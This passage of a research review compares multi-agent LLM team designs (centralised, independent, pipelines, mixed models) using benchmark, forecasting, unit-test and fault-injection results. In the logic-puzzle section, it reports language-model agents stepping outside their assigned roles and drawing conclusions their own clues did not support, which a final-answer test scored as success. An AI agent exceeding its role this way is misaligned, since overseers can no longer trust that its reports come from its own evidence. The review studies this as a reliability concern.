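New models are a harder test, and the equation's prediction of the best type of group was wrong for all three. It predicted that a hybrid group would do best on the web benchmark with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, scoring 56%. The hybrids scored 39%, 44% and 40%, while the best groups scored 48%, 50% and 48%. With GPT-5.2, even a single agent did better than the recommended hybrid, scoring 45%. The equation's average error on these models was still modest, at 7.7 percentage points, which again shows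 that average error is a poor guide to whether the equation identifies the best option.

The claim that groups struggle when a task involves many tools has even less support. Each benchmark has a fixed number of tools, so the 260 configurations cover only six values, and the effect is no longer significant in the cluster-robust test (p = 0.205). Workbench, with 16 tools, showed only small differences between groups and single agents, while PlanCraft, with four, showed the largest losses for groups. The December text's example calculation contradicts the claim, since it gives the single agent a penalty of 2.46 and the hybrid group only 0.39.

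### Error amplification is not a ratio of failures

The study's most quoted figures are probably its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised groups. The December version defined these as ratios of failure probability. The April version keeps the numbers but presents them as trace-level estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, and gives no formula.

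The original definition could not have been right. A single agent fails 53.4% of its tasks on average across the first four benchmarks, so a group that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1/0.534, or 1.87. A ratio of 17.2 would require the single agent to fail less than 6% of the time, and a ratio of 4.4 less than 23%, but its average failure rate was 37% even on the easiest of the four benchmarks. Under Banu's simple error model, a group of three agents can also have at most three times the failure rate of one.

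The failure rates themselves give much smaller numbers. The ratios below use the scores in the table of results:

| Benchmark | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Workbench | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| PlanCraft | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.55 |

A value below 1 means the group failed less often than the single agent. Independent agents in PlanCraft had the worst result, but they failed less than twice as often as the single agent.

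The December text also measures factual errors directly. Independent groups made 4.6% more than single agents, and groups whose members communicated made 22.7% fewer on average. The reduction was largest in finance, at 31.4%, probably because figures are easier to check than arguments.

The trace-level factor does not rank the groups by performance. Decentralised groups have a factor of 7.8, compared with 4.4 for centralised groups and 5.1 for hybrids, but in the December text they have the highest average success rate of the three. A developer who chose the organisation with the lowest factor of the three would choose centralised control for web browsing, where it brought no improvement.

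In the same text, Kim and colleagues break down errors by type, which is more useful for understanding what a coordinator does. Their rates are below, with a dash where they report none.

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | – |
| Accumulated calculation errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
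| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | – |
| Coordination failure | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

An orchestrator reduced lost information the most and arithmetic errors much less. This fits the theoretical claim that a checker catches some kinds of error more easily than others.

The coordination failures counted here are misunderstood messages, conflicts over tasks and agents working from different versions of the facts. Independent agents score zero because they exchange no messages and share no tasks. This definition leaves out duplicated work, which is also a coordination failure and which nothing in an independent group prevents. The hybrid's 12.4% suggests that combining an orchestrator with direct messages between workers creates confusion about whom to follow, although Kim and colleagues attribute it more generally to the protocol's complexity.

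### What changed between the versions

The scores on the original four benchmarks and the 87% figure are the same in the paper's December and April versions, but many of the conclusions drawn from them have changed.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Cross-validated $R^2$ | 0.513 in the analysis, 0.524 in the abstract | 0.373 |
| Predicting a benchmark the equation has not seen | Works well ($R^2$ of 0.89) | Difficult |
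| 17.2 and 4.4 | Ratios of failure probability | Trace-level estimates |
| Difficulty with many tools | One of three dominant effects | A pattern in the data, not statistically confirmed |
| Index of the models' general ability | 34 to 66 | 42 to 71 |

For developers, the most important change concerns unseen benchmarks. In December, Kim and colleagues presented the equation as a way to choose an organisation for a new kind of task. By April, they had acknowledged that it does not reliably predict scores across tasks with different structures. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence of a general law of agent teams is probably relying on the December version.

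### Forecasting with the same information

Comparisons can also mislead when one system can look up more information than another. Three agents with three times as many steps as a single agent can open more web pages, so they may answer better only because they have read more. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, following an argument by Ao and colleagues, designed their forecasting experiment to rule out this explanation.

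They used 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. All the events were resolved after the training cutoff of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had the same tools, the same basic prompt and a limit of 1,500 output tokens per call. Agents could see a market's description and its price history, but web searches returned nothing.

The experiment had five arrangements:

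- Three independent agents made forecasts, and a program averaged them.
- Three agents debated, criticising and revising one another's forecasts over two rounds.
- An orchestrator split the question among three specialists and combined their answers.
- A pipeline passed the question through a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster in a fixed order.
- Three agents revised their forecasts until they were within five percentage points of one another or had finished three rounds.

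The measure of quality is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it was 0.249 for every arrangement. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. A group that gives a 90% probability to events that happen 60% of the time is overconfident and has a high calibration error. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. If a group gives every question the same probability, its resolution is zero.

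| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent, averaged | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Forced consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

No arrangement beat the market price, which the agents already had and which scores 0.152 on its own. This limits what the experiment can show. With no news to read, the agents had little to divide among themselves, and a group that mostly copied the market price would have done well.

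Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted that debate and forced consensus would lose minority views. Suppose two agents put an event at 60%, and a third has noticed something in the price history and puts it at 20%. Averaging gives 47%, which preserves some of the third agent's doubt. Under pressure to agree, the third agent may move to 55%, and that doubt is lost. Across many questions, this would lower resolution. The two arrangements that push agents towards agreement did have the lowest resolution.

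Forced consensus also had the highest calibration error, which would fit with agreement making the agents more confident without making them more accurate. But each calibration estimate rests on groups of about ten questions, so the differences in calibration error may be noise. The averages are also consistent with the agents starting from the same wrong guess, in which case there was no minority view to lose.

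The authors had expected the orchestrator to improve calibration because one agent makes the final judgement, but its calibration error was almost as high as that of forced consensus. They suggest that the orchestrator was uncertain how to interpret the specialists' answers.

None of the differences between arrangements is statistically significant. The clearest differences, between forced consensus and three other arrangements, have p-values of about 0.08 before correcting for ten comparisons. Repeatedly resampling the questions gives 95% intervals that exclude zero for the same three comparisons, but the 99% intervals include zero. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to determine whether forced consensus is worse, and that about 2,500 would be enough to resolve most of the remaining comparisons. Independent agents and the orchestrator performed so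 similarly that no realistic experiment of this design could distinguish them.

The orchestrator used 3.2 times as many tokens as the independent agents whose forecasts were averaged, and it forecast no better. The pipeline scored slightly better than the independent agents but used 3.6 times as many tokens. Token use is also the experiment's weakest control, since the experiment fixes what agents can look up but allows some of them far more text for reasoning. The paper reports that no arrangement reached its safety limit of 12,000 tokens per question, but all five averaged more than 15,000.

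The spread between arrangements was 0.121 on economic questions, about ten times the spread on sports questions. With only 16 or 17 questions per subject, the idea that subject affects the spread is still a hypothesis to test. It is plausible because a question about inflation involves more steps of reasoning than one about a football match.

### Writing unit tests

Kim and colleagues' coding evidence comes from 20 tasks per benchmark. *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns* (Agha and Miqdad, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, covers a narrower job with more repetition. Agents had to write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code works. Three arrangements of agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4, attempted the same 30 tasks three times each.

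| Arrangement | Success rate | Mean cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 81.1% | $0.083 |
| Sequential | 92.2% | $0.089 |
| Supervisor and workers | 54.4% | $0.308 |

The sequential arrangement, in which each agent finishes its part and hands the result to the next, succeeded in 83 of 90 attempts, against 73 for the single agent and 49 for the group with a supervisor. Agha and Miqdad call the supervised group hierarchical, but they use "hierarchical" and "centralised" for the same pattern, so the group is best compared with Kim and colleagues' centralised groups.

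The supervised group was also the slowest, with a median of 142 seconds per task. To find out why it did so badly, Agha and Miqdad read 66 records of agents at work, covering 22 tasks under each arrangement. They found that the supervisor was an information bottleneck in every task the group failed. Similarly, if the technical editor of the battery report described a patent to the chief editor in two sentences, the chief editor could not pass on the details another agent needed.

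The explanation is plausible, but a problem that appears in every failure doesn't necessarily cause the failures. It may also appear in the successes, since everything passes through the supervisor in both cases. A stronger test would keep the supervisor but give the workers the full code directly, to see whether the success rate recovers.

Agha and Miqdad also warn that they did not tune the prompts for each arrangement. This could easily matter more for a supervisor than for a single agent, because a supervisor has to be told how to delegate as well as how to do the job. The 90 attempts per arrangement cover only 30 different tasks, so they provide less information than attempts at 90 different tasks would. Still, the gap of 27 percentage points between the single agent and the supervised group is hard to explain by chance.

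### Why a form can win one task and lose another

Central control added substantial overhead in all three experiments. Kim and colleagues' centralised groups took 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent, and the supervised group in the thesis cost 3.7 times as much as one. In the forecasting experiment, the orchestrator cost 3.2 times as much as three independent agents, so the ratio to a single agent would be higher.

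Kim and colleagues estimate that turns grow roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a group about triples its turns. They conclude that three or four agents is the practical limit, but their own test with up to nine agents does not quite support this, because Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Extra turns cost money, so the practical limit depends on how much a better answer is worth, and it will differ between a casual web search and an analysis that guides a large investment.

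Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement among the experiments. An orchestrator is more useful in finance, where it can assign separate questions and compare the figures that agents return. Using one is riskier for unit tests, because each test has to fit specific code and an agent that sees only a summary of that code is likely to write a test that fails.

Independent agents look weak on most of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, but in forecasting they seem to perform well for the resources they use, probably because their work is combined differently. Kim and colleagues joined the agents' texts without comparing them, so wrong answers stayed in the result. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov averaged the agents' probabilities, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging is only possible when the answers are numbers or choices from a fixed list, so it would not work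 for plans to craft an item in Minecraft, for example. The conclusion that independent agents amplify errors therefore applies only when nobody compares their outputs.

The results on sequential tasks also conflict less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues did not test pipelines. Every group they tested did badly in PlanCraft, while pipelines had the best results in both forecasting and unit-test writing. In a pipeline, each stage goes to one agent, which starts after receiving the previous stage's result. The PlanCraft result is therefore evidence against using parallel groups on sequential tasks, but it is little evidence about pipelines. However, a mistake by the researcher agent in a pipeline reaches every agent after it.

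All of these explanations rely on comparing tasks that differ in many ways. Finance Agent and PlanCraft differ in subject, tools and scoring, as well as in how easily they divide into parts. A cleaner experiment would use one kind of task, such as financial analysis, and vary whether its parts are independent or each part needs the previous answer. If central control helped when the parts were independent and hurt when they were sequential, the structure of the task would be the likely cause.

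## Experiments with teams of different models and roles

In most of the experiments so far, every agent in a team ran on the same model. Developers often mix models to save money or in the hope that one model will catch another's mistakes. Studies of "diverse" teams also vary each agent's role prompt and its tools or information.

### What each kind of difference could do

Agents that run on different models may have learned different facts, so one may notice an error that another would repeat. But the models are rarely equally good, and a weak one can make the team's work worse. Agents may also misinterpret each other's output. If the chief editor of the battery report expects a table and the patent agent's model tends to write prose, some figures may not make it into the report.

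Agents that share a model can still have different role prompts, such as "you are a patent lawyer" and "you are a market analyst", which can help them divide the work. The prompts don't add knowledge that the model lacks, so the agents probably keep most of its blind spots.

Agents have a stronger reason to divide the work when they have different tools or information, for example when only one agent can search a patent database. But the other agents cannot easily check what that agent reports, and the team may fail if its message leaves out a crucial fact.

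Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested role prompts separately from models in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They drew agents from one pool of three small models and gave them either the same persona or different ones. On a set of school maths problems, 16 agents that voted scored 92.1% with different personas and 89.7% with the same one. The effect was often larger in debate, where different personas raised the score of eight agents from 75.4% to 85.7%. But eight agents with the same persona scored 90.5% when they voted, so different personas recovered only part of the accuracy lost by debating instead of voting.

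### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models to catch each other's errors depends on the models making different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025; not the Kim of the scaling study) tested this on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which has 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

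Using models from different companies only modestly reduces shared errors. When two models came from the same company, their agreement on errors was only about 2 percentage points higher on Helm and 7 points higher on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more on errors, even after controlling for company. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because both leaderboards use questions from a test that contains some wrong official answers. Two good models that reject a wrong official answer would count as making the same mistake.

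The pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Suppose a worker has answered a four-option question wrongly, and a checker answers it separately and approves the worker's answer if the two match. Suppose also that the checker gets half of these questions wrong, since they tend to be hard. With the agreement rate from Helm, the checker would approve 30% of the worker's errors, compared with about 17% if wrong answers were random.

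Now add a second checker that also misses 30% of errors. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

where $m$ is the share each checker misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The table applies this to the battery report, with four parts that are each wrong 10% of the time and checkers that do no damage.

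| Checkers | Errors that get through | Reports that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 11.5% |
| Two, unrelated misses ($\rho = 0$) | 9% | 3.6% |
| Two, partly shared misses ($\rho = 0.5$) | 19.5% | 7.6% |
| Two, identical misses ($\rho = 1$) | 30% | 11.5% |

If the checkers' misses have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the second checker loses about half its benefit. It is then worth having only if it ruins no more than about 4% of reports, compared with about 8% when the misses are uncorrelated. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because agreement rates on leaderboards do not convert directly into $\rho$.

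A checker that opens the cited source or reruns the calculation relies less on what its model learned in training. Giving the checker different tools may therefore help more than giving it a different model.

### Mixed teams against copies of the best model

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) was an early argument for combining different models. In its system, several models answer the same question and another model merges their answers. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with reference answers. WizardLM, a strong open model, scored 51.3% alone.

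The gain could come from mixing models or from collecting several answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations separately by merging six answers from WizardLM alone. This scored 65.7%, while a comparable mixture of six models scored 59.1%. The six models individually scored between 25% and 53%, so the mixture included much worse answers.

To measure the effects of quality and variety separately, Li and colleagues tried more than 70 sets of answers on each of three benchmarks. They changed the models and also the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Then they fitted the equation

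$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

where $t$ is the merged answer's score, $q$ the average quality of the separate answers and $d$ their variety. Raising quality by one standard deviation added between 2.6 and 4.7 points, while the same rise in variety added between 1.4 and 2.8. Variety therefore does help when quality stays constant, but a team can easily lose more from a weak member than it gains from that member's different perspective.

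Two models of almost equal ability provide a fairer test. On a general knowledge benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.4% alone and Qwen2-7B scored 66.2%. Merging six Llama answers gave 71.3%, merging six Qwen answers gave 69.0%, and merging three of each gave 70.7%. The mixed team scored slightly above the average of the two single-model teams but below the better one.

A developer can use copies of the best model only if they know which model is best. When Li and colleagues combined questions from three subjects, the top mixture of models scored 60.0% and copies of the best overall model scored 59.7%. Copies of the best model for each subject scored 62.7%, but this requires knowing the subject of each question in advance.

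Yang and colleagues' main claim is that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. However, their chart of the effect of mixing models compares a mixture of three models with the average of the single-model runs, so it does not show whether the mixture beats the best single model.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, suggest that the result depends on how a team combines its answers. If a judge picks one answer instead of merging them all, bad answers do little harm as long as the judge recognises them. Their model gives the skill the judge needs for a mixed team to match the best single model:

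$$s^* = \frac{\mu_{\text{best}} - M}{O - M}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{best}}$ is the average quality of the best model's answers, $M$ is the average quality of the mixed team's answers, and $O$ is the average quality of the best answer in each set. If these are 70, 60 and 80, $s^*$ is 0.5. A judge that chose at random would average 60 and a perfect judge would average 80, so the judge has to achieve half of that 20-point improvement to match the best model's average of 70.

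They tested this on 42 tasks, comparing each team's answer with that of a single Claude Opus model. A win rate of 0.5 means the team had no advantage over the single model.

| Team | How it combined answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Judge picks one | 0.810 |
| Identical | Judge picks one | 0.512 |
| Mixed | Majority vote | 0.496 |
| Mixed | Merging | 0.179 |

The ranking is more convincing than the size of the effect. The initial evaluation was partly circular, because the judging used to select answers overlapped with the judging used to score them. With fully independent judges, the direction of the results held but the win rates shrank by 53–67%. The model also rests on the assumption that a judge has almost nothing to choose between when the answers come from copies of one LLM. That seems too strong, since Li and colleagues merged WizardLM's repeated answers and raised its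 score by more than 12 points.

Majority voting discards a correct answer if only a minority of models give it. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but weaker models would also have lowered the score by outvoting stronger ones.

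A developer can instead choose team members deliberately. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method that scores candidates for quality and for how rarely they fail on the same questions. Teams chosen this way consistently beat teams of the same size chosen from the same candidates for quality alone. This is better evidence that diversity helps than a comparison with a random mixture, but it does not show whether copies of the best model would have done as well.

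### Matching models to jobs

In all of these comparisons, a team votes on, merges or chooses between complete answers to one question. In *X-MAS*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), the agents have different jobs. The researchers tested 27 models at five jobs: answering, revising, combining answers, planning and evaluating. They then took three existing agent systems and one of their own, kept the roles, prompts and message routes, and gave each job to a model that had scored well at it.

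Mixed teams drawn from four ordinary chat models scored 2.3 to 5.7 points more than the best uniform team, averaged over five subjects. The gains were larger when teams combined a chat model with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the researchers' own system rose from 23% to 70%.

These gains come from putting models where they work well rather than from variety itself. When the researchers assigned models without using the models' test results, three of five mixed teams did slightly better than the uniform teams, one did slightly worse than the best uniform team, and one did far worse, at 24.8%.

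Some uniform teams also failed for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of the subject. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, scored 79.2% on maths problems when its copies debated, but 2.4% in AgentVerse, a system with more specialised roles. It could evidently do the maths, so it probably failed at planning, evaluating or following the required format. Giving those jobs to another model avoids the failure, and this is probably the clearest way mixing models improves coordination.

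The tasks are still benchmark questions with a fixed workflow, so the agents depend on one another's output for only a few steps.

### Discussion among unequal members

Unequal ability matters more when agents have to persuade each other. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, teams of different models scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member in relative terms.

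To find out whether the teams had failed to identify the expert or failed to listen to it, the researchers told some teams who the expert was. This helped only modestly. In the conversations, agents tended to look for a middle position between the expert's view and everyone else's. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams compromised more.

Similar shortfalls occurred when agents had different information. In one exercise, a team had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and only one agent received the coastguard's reasoning. The team still did substantially worse than that agent alone. Some of these teams consisted of four copies of one model, so the problem can occur without mixing models.

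This evidence comes from discussions followed by a vote, where a weak agent has as much influence as a strong one. An orchestrator could in principle give the expert's answer more weight, but it would need a way to determine when to do so.

### Mixed teams searching the web

Kim and colleagues tested mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, which is closer to sustained joint work because agents search over many steps and use what others find. They paired a strong model with a weak one from the same company: GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

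The scores for centralised teams are:

| Company | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Google | 18% | 23% | 37% |

In decentralised teams, three peers debated and then voted:

| Company | Two strong, one weak | One strong, two weak | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 56% | 51% | 50% |
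| Anthropic | 45% | 48% | 43% |
| Google | 47% | 37% | 43% |

Mixing models lowered centralised teams' scores by an average of 12.6 percentage points, including a team that combined two companies' models, and raised peer teams' scores by an average of 2.0. Each team answered 100 questions, so any of the differences among the peer teams could be due to chance. The losses in the centralised OpenAI and Google teams are less likely to be due to chance.

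Kim and colleagues conclude that the workers' ability matters more than the orchestrator's. The results for all three companies' models fit this conclusion, but the gaps are only 2 to 5 points, and by chance alone all three would favour the same side a quarter of the time. They also report that a team of Anthropic models with a weak orchestrator did 31% better than an all-strong team. That figure is based on a score of 32% for the all-strong team, but their detailed results imply a score of 43%, in which case the team with the weak orchestrator did slightly worse.

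These comparisons mostly test the effect of unequal ability, since replacing a strong agent with a weak one lowers the team's average quality as well as adding variety. One team avoids this problem by combining two strong models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as orchestrator and GPT-5 as workers. It scored 17%, the lowest of the 13 mixed teams, while an all-Gemini team scored 37% and an all-GPT-5 team 34%. The models may have misunderstood each other's instructions or reports, but one team's result is not enough to establish this, and a technical incompatibility could produce the same score.

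The peer results look better than those of Pappu and colleagues partly because the baselines differ. Pappu and colleagues compare a team with its best member working alone, while Kim and colleagues compare it with a team of three strong agents. The tasks may also contribute, because a weak agent that finds the right web page can show it to the others, but on a question without sources it can offer only its opinion.

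The peer results are useful to developers mainly for saving money, because a team of one GPT-5 and two GPT-5 nano agents did about as well as a team of three GPT-5 agents.

### A solved puzzle with broken roles

A team can also complete its task while its agents ignore the division of labour. *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents had different clues to a logic puzzle. The task was to work out who lives in each of four houses, and which colour, pet and drink go with each. One agent had clues about things that go together, another about position, and the third about what cannot be true, so none could solve the puzzle alone. A language model acted as orchestrator and chose which agent to ask and what to ask about. It saw only a shared record of the remaining possibilities.

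The researchers used the same orchestrator in three runs and changed the workers. In two runs the workers were language models, with clues written in ordinary language in one run and in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language, in the other. In the third run the workers were programs that apply logical rules exactly. Afterwards, the researchers replayed the log and checked whether each agent's own clues supported its conclusions.

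| Workers | Result | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Steps that kept to the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, ordinary language | Solved | 48 | 13 | 88.9% |
| Language models, Prolog style | Solved | 40 | 14 | 81.0% |
| Logic programs | Stalled | 31 | 5 | 100% |

The language models ruled out possibilities that their clues did not exclude, four times in one run and 12 times in the other. For example, the agent with clues about position cannot tell from them that the fourth house is not red. If it rules out red anyway, the elimination is correct and the puzzle moves forward, but the agent has guessed or used reasoning that belonged to another agent. A test of only the final answer would count both runs as complete successes.

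Some breaches may be minor, because the scoring rules also count an agent as breaking its role if it rules out something the shared record has already excluded, which is merely redundant.

Osama and colleagues suggest that language models may coordinate well partly because they break the rules, and that workers that follow the rules expose the orchestrator's weakness. The second point is plausible, because the orchestrator kept asking similar questions after progress had stopped. But no agent has to break its role to solve the puzzle. Each step follows from one agent's clues, the shared record and the rule that each value occurs once. An ordinary program that asked each agent about every open question in turn should therefore solve it, provided the agents apply that rule. Running such a program with the same logic solvers would show whether the orchestrator or the solvers caused the stall.

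The evidence is also limited, because it comes from one puzzle and mostly from single runs. The paper's introduction reports that a team with logic programs did solve the puzzle after the researchers added checks on the orchestrator's plans, but the results tables do not include that run.

Replaying the log may be more useful than the scores. If the battery report's patent agent is supposed to confirm a claim from patents alone, a correct confirmation drawn from its model's training data is not an independent check. Replaying the log works well for a puzzle because the researchers can calculate exactly what each set of clues allows, but for a research report someone would have to judge whether the patents the agent read support what it wrote.

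## Experiments that make one agent faulty

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers take a working group of agents, make one agent's output wrong at a known rate, and measure how far the group's score falls. They know which agent is faulty because they introduced the errors themselves, whereas Osama and colleagues had to replay the log of their logic puzzle to find out which agents had gone wrong.

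The definition of the fault rate affects the comparison. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies the rate to each tool step and uses the same set of random seeds for every method. At 10% per step, a three-step run has a 27% chance of at least one fault and a ten-step run has a 65% chance. Groups with an orchestrator tend to take more steps, so a per-step rate exposes them to more faults. Making one agent faulty for the whole run avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which agent is faulty.

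In the battery report, a faulty patent agent might give the wrong expiry date for a patent, which the chief editor might notice. A faulty chief editor might tell all four agents to research the wrong kind of battery, and their work would be on the wrong subject even if they did it competently. If a message gets lost, the patent agent's correct findings never arrive. Centralised and hierarchical groups are most exposed to a faulty orchestrator, and pipelines to any faulty stage or lost handoff. Among peers, a wrong claim can reach more agents directly.

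### Faulty workers in linear, flat and hierarchical groups

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, later revised and extended). It tested six existing agent systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on programming, trick arithmetic, translation and judging which of two answers is better. In the linear systems, work passes one way from agent to agent. In the flat systems, agents talk back and forth, and the hierarchical systems combine one-way messages with discussion.

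The researchers made one agent faulty either by rewriting its role description so that it made subtle mistakes, or by altering its messages after it wrote them. The second method let them choose what share of the messages contained errors. The average programming score fell from 64.7 to 60.6 when a fifth of the faulty agent's messages contained errors, and to 39.1 when all of them did.

Across all tasks, linear systems lost an average of 23.7 points out of 100, flat systems 10.5 and hierarchical systems 5.5. Huang and colleagues attribute this ranking to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. Their explanation fits MAD, one of the hierarchical systems, very well. Two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides, so when one debater is faulty, the judge still has a sound answer to choose.

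A chief editor who gives each agent a different source has no such second version. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) makes the same point about trees of agents in general. MAD also has no managers between the judge and the debaters. Its result supports duplicating work under a judge more than it supports using a chain of command.

The programming scores with GPT-3.5 show how much the two hierarchical systems differ. A syntax error breaks the rules of the programming language, while a semantic error leaves code that looks normal but does the wrong thing.

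| System | Structure | No fault | Errors of meaning | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

AgentVerse lost 23.2 points with semantic errors, the same as the linear MetaGPT, and lost more than either linear system with syntax errors. Self-collaboration lost almost nothing to syntax errors because it runs the code through a compiler. MAD's score rose. Huang and colleagues found that an obvious error sometimes leads another agent to ask for a correction, which also fixes existing mistakes.

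With only two systems per structure, the experiment cannot separate the effect of structure from the effects of prompts, tools and number of agents. A smaller but cleaner test in the appendix compares one agent leading three others with four agents that all exchange answers. On 50 arithmetic questions, making one agent faulty meant that the group with a leader got three or four fewer questions right, depending on the method, and the group of peers got four or six fewer. This favours having a leader, but only by one or two questions.

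### Checks that work without a hierarchy

Huang and colleagues also tried to make the weaker structures more resilient. They told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. When they altered the coder's messages in Self-collaboration, which is a pipeline, using both checks raised its score from 40.9 to 73.8, compared with 76.2 with no fault. That is a loss of 2.4 points, while MAD, which is a hierarchy, lost 8.5 to the same kind of error. A pipeline with these checks can therefore withstand a faulty worker without being reorganised as a hierarchy.

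The inspector never failed in these tests, but *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did test a faulty checker. It used Table-Critic, a system in which one agent answers questions about a table and a judge sends wrong answers back for revision. The researchers told the judge, wrongly, to trust the answers, and put errors into those answers. With GPT-5, the system then completed only 6% of the tasks it could normally do. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, it completed 71%, because that judge often questioned the answers anyway. A badly configured checker can therefore do more harm when its model follows instructions more closely. The simple error model leaves this out because it assumes a constant detection rate.

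*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the orchestrator in Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent team, often flagged that the group was repeating itself but did not respond effectively.

### Whether the advantage held with newer models

Huang and colleagues repeated their comparison with Llama-3.1-70B. When they rewrote a worker's role, hierarchical systems lost 9.2 points, flat ones 37.8 and linear ones 61.9. When they altered messages, hierarchical systems still lost the least, at 20.5 points, but linear systems lost less than flat ones (35.1 against 40.2). Hierarchical systems also ranked ahead of linear ones with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. All of these models date from 2024.

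Jia and colleagues' results with GPT-5 suggest that checking helps. After a fault in the plan, MetaGPT completed 56% of the tasks it could normally do, while Table-Critic completed more than 89%. However, MetaGPT was writing code and Table-Critic was answering questions about tables, so the difference may come partly from the task. Table-Critic's loop of criticism and revision protected it, and a group of peers could use the same kind of loop.

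Most faults in a single worker may do little damage on question-answering tasks. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six workflows, including hierarchical, sequential and debating ones, with three Qwen models. An error given to one agent lowered scores by about 2 to 4 points, so one organisation could not be much more robust to it than another. The same kind of error in the input shared by all the agents lowered scores by 16 to 27 points.

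*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found the opposite of Huang and colleagues' result for linear groups. It started with a group in which every agent could message every other, made one agent faulty, and removed links until only a chain remained. The chain was the most robust, reducing the error's effect by up to 19%. This is probably because a chain exposes fewer agents to the mistake, which helps if the others can answer the question themselves. That condition does not hold in MetaGPT, where the tester needs the engineer's code.

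Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used their fault-injection tool, AgentChaos, to test five agent systems with four models. The systems ranked in the same order of robustness with every model, which suggests that design affects robustness independently of the model. But faults that persisted through a run outweighed the advantages of any design.

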